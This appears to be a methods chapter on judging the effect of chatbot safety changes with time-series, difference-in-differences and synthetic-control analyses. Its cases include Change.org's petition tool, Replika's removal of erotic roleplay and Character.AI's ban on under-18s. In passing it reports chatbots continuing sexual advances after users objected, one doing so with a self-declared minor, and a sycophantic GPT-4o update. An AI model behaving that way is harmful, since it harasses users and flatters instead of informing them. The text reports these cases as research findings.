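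No user reads a replayed reply or acts on it, so a replay can't show how many people in distress would do better, or whether a refused user would get the same instructions elsewhere and use them to harm someone. To learn about those outcomes, the makers have to observe people after the product changes.

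## Comparing a product before and after a change

Many safety changes reach everyone on the same date without an experiment, so we don't know what would have happened without the change. Delarue and Lobel would use prior knowledge to put bounds on that outcome. Three common methods instead forecast it from the product's own past or from other products.

### Three forecasts for one month

Suppose a hotline for victims records which chatbot produced the material that harmed them. The makers of one chatbot launch a filter for all users at the start of month 5. They have monthly counts of reports about their own product and about two unchanged products, A and B.

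| Month | Product with the filter | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 100 | 116 |
| 3 | 108 | 100 | 132 |
| 4 | 112 | 100 | 148 |
| 5 (filter on) | 104 | 88 | 144 |

An interrupted time series can be fitted to the product's own history alone. Its usual form is:

*Y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + θ*D*ₜ + ψ*D*ₜ(*t* − *T*) + noise

Here *T* is the month of the launch, and *D*ₜ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The trend before the launch is *b*, the jump at the launch is θ, and the change in slope afterwards is ψ. The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the launch. Reports had been rising by 4 a month, so the forecast for month 5 is 116. The observed number was 104, so the estimated effect is 104 − 116 = −12.

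Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison products from the change in the treated one. The filtered product averaged 106 reports before the launch and had 104 after it, a change of −2. Products A and B together averaged 112 before and 116 after, a change of +4. The estimated effect is −2 − 4 = −6 reports. The products can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the filter, the filtered product would have changed by as much as the others did.

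A synthetic control is a weighted mix of comparison products. The analyst chooses weights that make the mix follow the treated product as closely as possible before the launch. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1. Three-quarters of A plus a quarter of B gives 100, 104, 108 and 112, which matches the filtered product exactly. In month 5 the same mix gives 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 144 = 102, so the estimated effect is +2. The analyst assumes that a mix that matched before the launch would have kept matching without the change.

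| Method | Forecast without the filter | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | 116 | −12 |
| Difference-in-differences | 110 | −6 |
| Synthetic control | 102 | +2 |

Depending on the method, the same five months of data suggest a clear benefit, a smaller benefit or slight harm. Something seems to have lowered reports everywhere in month 5, since A fell by 12 and B fell after months of growth. The interrupted time series estimate includes that fall in the filter's effect. The difference-in-differences estimate is also doubtful because it assumes parallel trends, and reports for A and B together had been rising by 8 a month, twice as fast as for the filtered product.

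The synthetic control is the most believable here because fitting it to months 1 and 2 alone would have given the same weights, and those weights correctly predict months 3 and 4. But four months is a short record, and with dozens of products to choose from, some mix would match by luck. The makers should choose the method and the comparison products before the launch so that they can't pick whichever of the three answers they like.

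### When blocked users move to the comparison product

A rival chatbot is a poor comparison if the filter causes people who misuse the product to switch to the rival, even though the same news and holidays affect both.

Suppose the filtered product and one rival would each have 100 reports a month without the filter. The filter prevents 80 of the product's reports, but half of the blocked users succeed on the rival, which then has 140. Difference-in-differences gives (20 − 100) − (140 − 100) = −120, a larger reduction than the 100 reports the product would have had without the filter. The actual reduction is 80 reports on the product and 40 across both products.

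With 19 rivals instead of one, the displaced users might spread out so that each rival gains about 2 reports. The estimate would then be about −82, close to the true effect on the product. But the 40 displaced reports would still occur, and a rise of 2 at each rival would be hard to tell from chance. Adding more rivals improves the estimate for the product but does not show how much harm has moved. To find that out, the makers need a measure of the total, such as all the hotline's reports about any chatbot.

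A better comparison is something blocked users can't easily move to. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of deepfake sites used other sections of the same site for comparison. The makers could use reports about a different harm on their own product, as long as the filter doesn't affect that harm and victims don't change how they describe what happened.

### Fake launches

With one product and one launch, all users belong to a single treated cluster, so the number of users does not determine how uncertain the estimated effect is. Analysts can instead apply the same method to cases without a launch and count how often it finds an effect at least as large.

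A placebo date is an earlier date on which nothing changed. Suppose the makers run the interrupted time series analysis on 20 placebo dates and find a fall of at least 12 at five of them. A fall of 12 is then ordinary for this product, even without a change. But neighbouring dates share most of their data, so these 20 tests give less information than 20 tests on separate data would.

A placebo product is a comparison product that the analyst treats as if it had launched the filter, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did with the unaffected sections of each site. The analyst usually measures the gap between each product and its own synthetic control, then ranks the products by the ratio of the typical gap after the launch to the typical gap before it. A gap that grew from 2 to 12 has a ratio of 6. A gap that grew from 10 to 20 is larger, but its ratio is only 2 because the synthetic control already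 fit that product poorly before the launch.

With 19 comparison products there are 20 ratios. If the real product has the highest, the *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and no result can give a smaller one. In general:

smallest *p*-value = 1/(number of comparison products + 1)

With only two comparison products, the hotline example can't give a *p*-value below 1/3. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 comparison products. On the deepfake sites, 4chan had by far the largest rise in posts, but ranking first among 10 sections gives a *p*-value of only 0.10.

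These *p*-values also assume that each of the 20 products was equally likely to get the filter, as would be true in a randomized experiment. But companies tend to act when things look bad. If a product usually has about 100 reports a month and its makers launch a filter after an unusual month of 130, reports will probably fall whether or not the filter works. Ranking it against products that had no such spike won't show whether this happened. A fairer check would compare the fall with what happened after earlier spikes when nobody did anything.

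### Petitions in four countries

A company can get a better comparison by releasing a change in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studies such a release at Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The tool isn't a safety change, but the same study design would work for one.

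Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had the tool from the start of October 2023. Australians got it about 11 weeks later. The researchers compared those 11 weeks with 65 weeks before any country had the tool. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users, because they could not tell who had it. Their regression has the same form as the usual one for stepped-wedge trials:

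*Y*ₖₜ = αₖ + λₜ + β*Z*ₖₜ + noise

Here αₖ and λₜ are the levels for country *k* and week *t*, *Z*ₖₜ is 1 where people had the tool and 0 elsewhere, and β is the difference-in-differences estimate. The analysis covered 279,131 petitions.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | +53.6 words | +47.1 to +60.2 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +1.49 | +1.14 to +1.83 |
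| Average similarity between petitions | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Petitions became 49% longer and 23% more alike when people had access to the tool. Independent raters judged these petitions better written and more persuasive, but the petitions were no more likely to attract comments or reach ten signatures.

Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have improved the petitions' style but not their substance, that readers may have suspected the use of AI, or that writers may have promoted their petitions less. Petitions may also compete for the same readers, as the French job seekers competed for jobs. If so, a better text would stop helping once every writer had the tool.

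The main weakness is that Australia was the only control. The researchers calculated uncertainty from variation between months, which doesn't account for a lasting change in only one country. A permutation test that varies which of the four countries lacked the tool has only four possible assignments, so its smallest possible *p*-value is 0.25. Australia also held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week of the comparison. If the referendum made Australians more likely to comment on petitions, the tool would look worse than it was.

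A referendum can't explain why petitions in three other countries suddenly became 50% longer, so the evidence for an effect on the text is strong. It is less certain that outcomes did not improve. A separate synthetic control analysis that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results, which adds a little support.

The researchers registered their difference-in-differences plan in advance and checked whether earlier trends were parallel. The trends were not parallel for the number of people writing petitions, so they dropped the method for that outcome and compared the actual numbers with a forecast. The comparison showed no clear change.

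### Thirty disruptions to AI companions

Most companies don't leave a country out of a change to give researchers a control group. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied changes without one. They found 30 cases, on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, in which a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. These included shutdowns, new models, message limits and bans on romantic conversation. Half of the 30 had a safety or regulatory reason.

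The researchers could identify a clear starting date and find enough discussion on Reddit for 19 of the 30 events. They collected 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the platforms, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used automated classifiers to flag language that suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score the emotional tone of grief.

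To allow for news and seasons, the team gathered posts over the same dates from three communities that the events should not have affected. One discusses films, one mental health, and one Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. For event *i* on day *t*, counted from the start of the event, the model was in outline:

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ*t* + λᵢ*x*ᵢₜ + θᵢ*D*ₜ + ψᵢ*tD*ₜ

This is an interrupted time series with one addition, *x*ᵢₜ, the levels in the three control communities that day. The model was also hierarchical and Bayesian. It treated the 19 jumps θᵢ as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for an event with little data also used data from the other events, and it gave a range of probable values for the average jump.

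| Type of expression | Average change in odds at the start | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

These are changes in odds, not percentage points. If the classifier had flagged 2% of posts for suicidal thoughts before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The interval for suicidal expression includes zero, but Do and colleagues still count the rise as a finding because their rule limited the expected share of results that point in the wrong direction, which doesn't require each interval to exclude zero. A rise is likely, but it could be tiny or twice the estimate. Grief-related language also became more emotionally intense, again with an interval that includes zero. No change in average depression or loneliness met the rule.

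The jump was larger when a change removed something that users relied on to keep up the relationship. For suicidal expression, the odds rose by 46% more in such events than in others (interval 10% to 91%). Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. These comparisons split 19 events by four yes-or-no features, so one or two unusual events could account for much of the difference. Contrary to the other results, the events that interrupted relationships most had more positive grief language.

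The best feature of the study is that it pools 19 events spread over three years. A news story might explain a jump on one platform, but it is unlikely to explain an average jump across all 19 events.

The bigger problem is how the events were selected. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction. Suppose companies make 100 changes, of which 20 raise anxious posts by 10% and provoke protests, while 80 have no effect and pass unnoticed. The average effect is 2%, but a study of only the protested changes would find 10%. The results therefore apply to changes that upset people, and a company shouldn't use them to predict the effect of a typical safety update.

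The control communities also would not reflect the effect of a lawsuit or a frightening news report about AI companions, either of which could both upset users and push the company into making the change. Conversely, if distressed users also posted in the mental health community, the model would have subtracted part of the real effect.

Reddit posters are probably more attached to their companions than the average user. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in earlier tests, so many of the posts they flag could be false positives when real cases are rare. For example, someone who writes that an update "is killing me" may only be annoyed. Do and colleagues accept that they measured what communities expressed, not the mental health of individuals. Their results are good evidence that such changes can hurt existing users, but they don't show how many users are hurt or how badly.

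### Replika without erotic roleplay

Researchers have studied one of the 30 events more closely. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning, and companions that used to flirt began asking to change the subject.

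*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
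| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by 1 point in 2022, a difference of 12 points. They also compared the removal with a harmless update in June 2023, after which the negative share fell by 4 points. Both comparisons are difference-in-differences estimates that use Replika at another time as the control for Replika in February 2023.

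The statistical tests treated each day as a separate observation, although anger on one day tends to continue into the next. Ranking the three periods could not give a *p*-value below 1/3, because there was only one control year and one control update. The posts themselves are better evidence. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the person's Replika, which people who were sad for unrelated reasons would rarely do.

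The size of the effect on users is much less clear, because the number of posts quadrupled. Suppose a community has 1,000 posts a day, of which 50 are anxious. If the members who wrote those 50 start posting twice as often, the share of anxious posts rises from 5% to 9.5% without anyone becoming more anxious. A researcher could reduce this problem by following the same people before and after the change.

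De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data can't establish causation, so they also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion turned cold rated how much they expected to mourn at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. An option to restore the old companion lowered the rating from 51 to 39. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but people may not predict their feelings accurately.

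None of this measures whom the removal protected. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) found 800 reviews of Replika, written between 2017 and 2023, that complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Some users reported that its advances continued after they had asked it to stop. Users like these had reason to welcome the removal rather than mourn it on Reddit. The Reddit posts alone show only the harm the removal did, but counting such reviews before and after February 2023 would give some idea of the benefit.

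### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s

The methods so far assume a clear starting date, but some changes are phased in. Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that other users have created, announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. According to Do and colleagues, it first limited them to two hours a day and then removed their access. The full ban took effect on 25 November.

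Suppose teenagers had spent 100,000 hours a day in these chats in September, 60,000 in mid-November and 10,000 in December. The fall to December is 50,000 hours a day if measured from November, but 90,000 if measured from September. The November figure is already lower because of the two-hour limit and because some teenagers left early, knowing the ban was coming. Anticipation can also increase use before a ban, if people spend more time saying goodbye. Researchers usually deal with these effects by leaving out the weeks between the announcement and the full change, as the petition study did with its test period.

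A gradual release causes a similar problem even if nobody announces it. Suppose a filter reaches another quarter of users each week for four weeks, and each step prevents another 15 reports a week, for a total of 60 a week. An analyst who looks only for a jump in the first week will find a drop of 15 weekly reports. An analyst who also fits a new slope to the first four weeks and extends it will predict a drop of 120 by week 8, although the real drop stops at 60.

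Other changes to Character.AI make comparisons over long periods unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying press coverage of a court declaration by the chief executive, reports that the company added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. To save money, it also moved from developing its own models to adapting publicly available ones. If teenagers were happier or less happy in summer 2026 than a year earlier, the ban would be only one of several possible reasons.

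A researcher could compare teenagers with adults on the same platform, since adults had the advertisements and the new models but not the ban. This works only if those changes affected both groups alike and the platform knows who is a teenager. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the platform's enforcement of age limits as weak and notes anecdotal reports that young people still get in. Suppose 1,000 teenagers and 9,000 adults use the platform, and 300 of the teenagers return with a false age. The company's records would show that teenage use had ended and adult use had grown by 3%, even though 30% of the teenagers would still be there, without any protection meant for minors.

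Surveying teenagers outside the platform would avoid that error and could also cover those who moved to another chatbot. Researchers can use interviews and posts to help decide what to ask. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users of companion chatbots felt age restrictions took away a way to cope, while others wanted sensible limits and a block on sexual material rather than a complete ban. One user described a chatbot that kept using sexual language after they had said they were underage. A survey only about loneliness would miss how the ban helped that person.

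### Reversing a change and repeating it

A company can test a change again by withdrawing it and then restoring it. If reports of harm fall when the company turns on a filter, rise when it turns the filter off and fall again when it turns the filter back on, any other explanation has to account for the timing of all three shifts. Suppose a shift of the right size and direction happens by chance in one month out of 20. One such shift is weak evidence, but if the shifts are independent, all three would happen at the right times by chance only once in 8,000 (20³).

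The periods before and after a reversal may not be comparable, because companies choose when to reverse a change. They tend to do so when complaints are at their worst, and complaints often fade even without a reversal. An accidental outage is better evidence because nobody chose its date. If a fault turned off a safety filter for two days, the company could compare those days with the days around them, although some of the extra harm might come from people who had been retrying blocked requests for weeks.

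Replika had such a reversal on 24 March 2023, when Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions, including erotic roleplay. De Freitas and colleagues studied the removal using posts that stop at the end of February, so their data can't show whether the distress lifted. Even with later data, the comparison would need care. Restoration was optional, so the people who chose it were probably those who had missed the old version most. Some of the unhappiest users may also have left before it was offered.

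Ignoring reversals can also distort an analysis. *Disrupted Companionship* gave each of its 30 events a single starting date and did not model reversals separately. One of those events was the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, which OpenAI began to withdraw four days after launch. A 14-day window after that launch would cover the update, its withdrawal and more than a week of the restored model.

If harm does not return after a reversal, the makers can't conclude that the change had no effect. Teenagers who left during a ban may have found something else to do, and misusers who moved to another product may have stayed there. Like a switchback, a reversal works best for effects that stop when the change does. For lasting effects, the makers may also lose the chance to repeat the test. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and according to the company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai*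 (2026), the platform will close if no buyer will keep it running. A closure would end the teenagers' and adults' chats together, so the makers could no longer compare the two.
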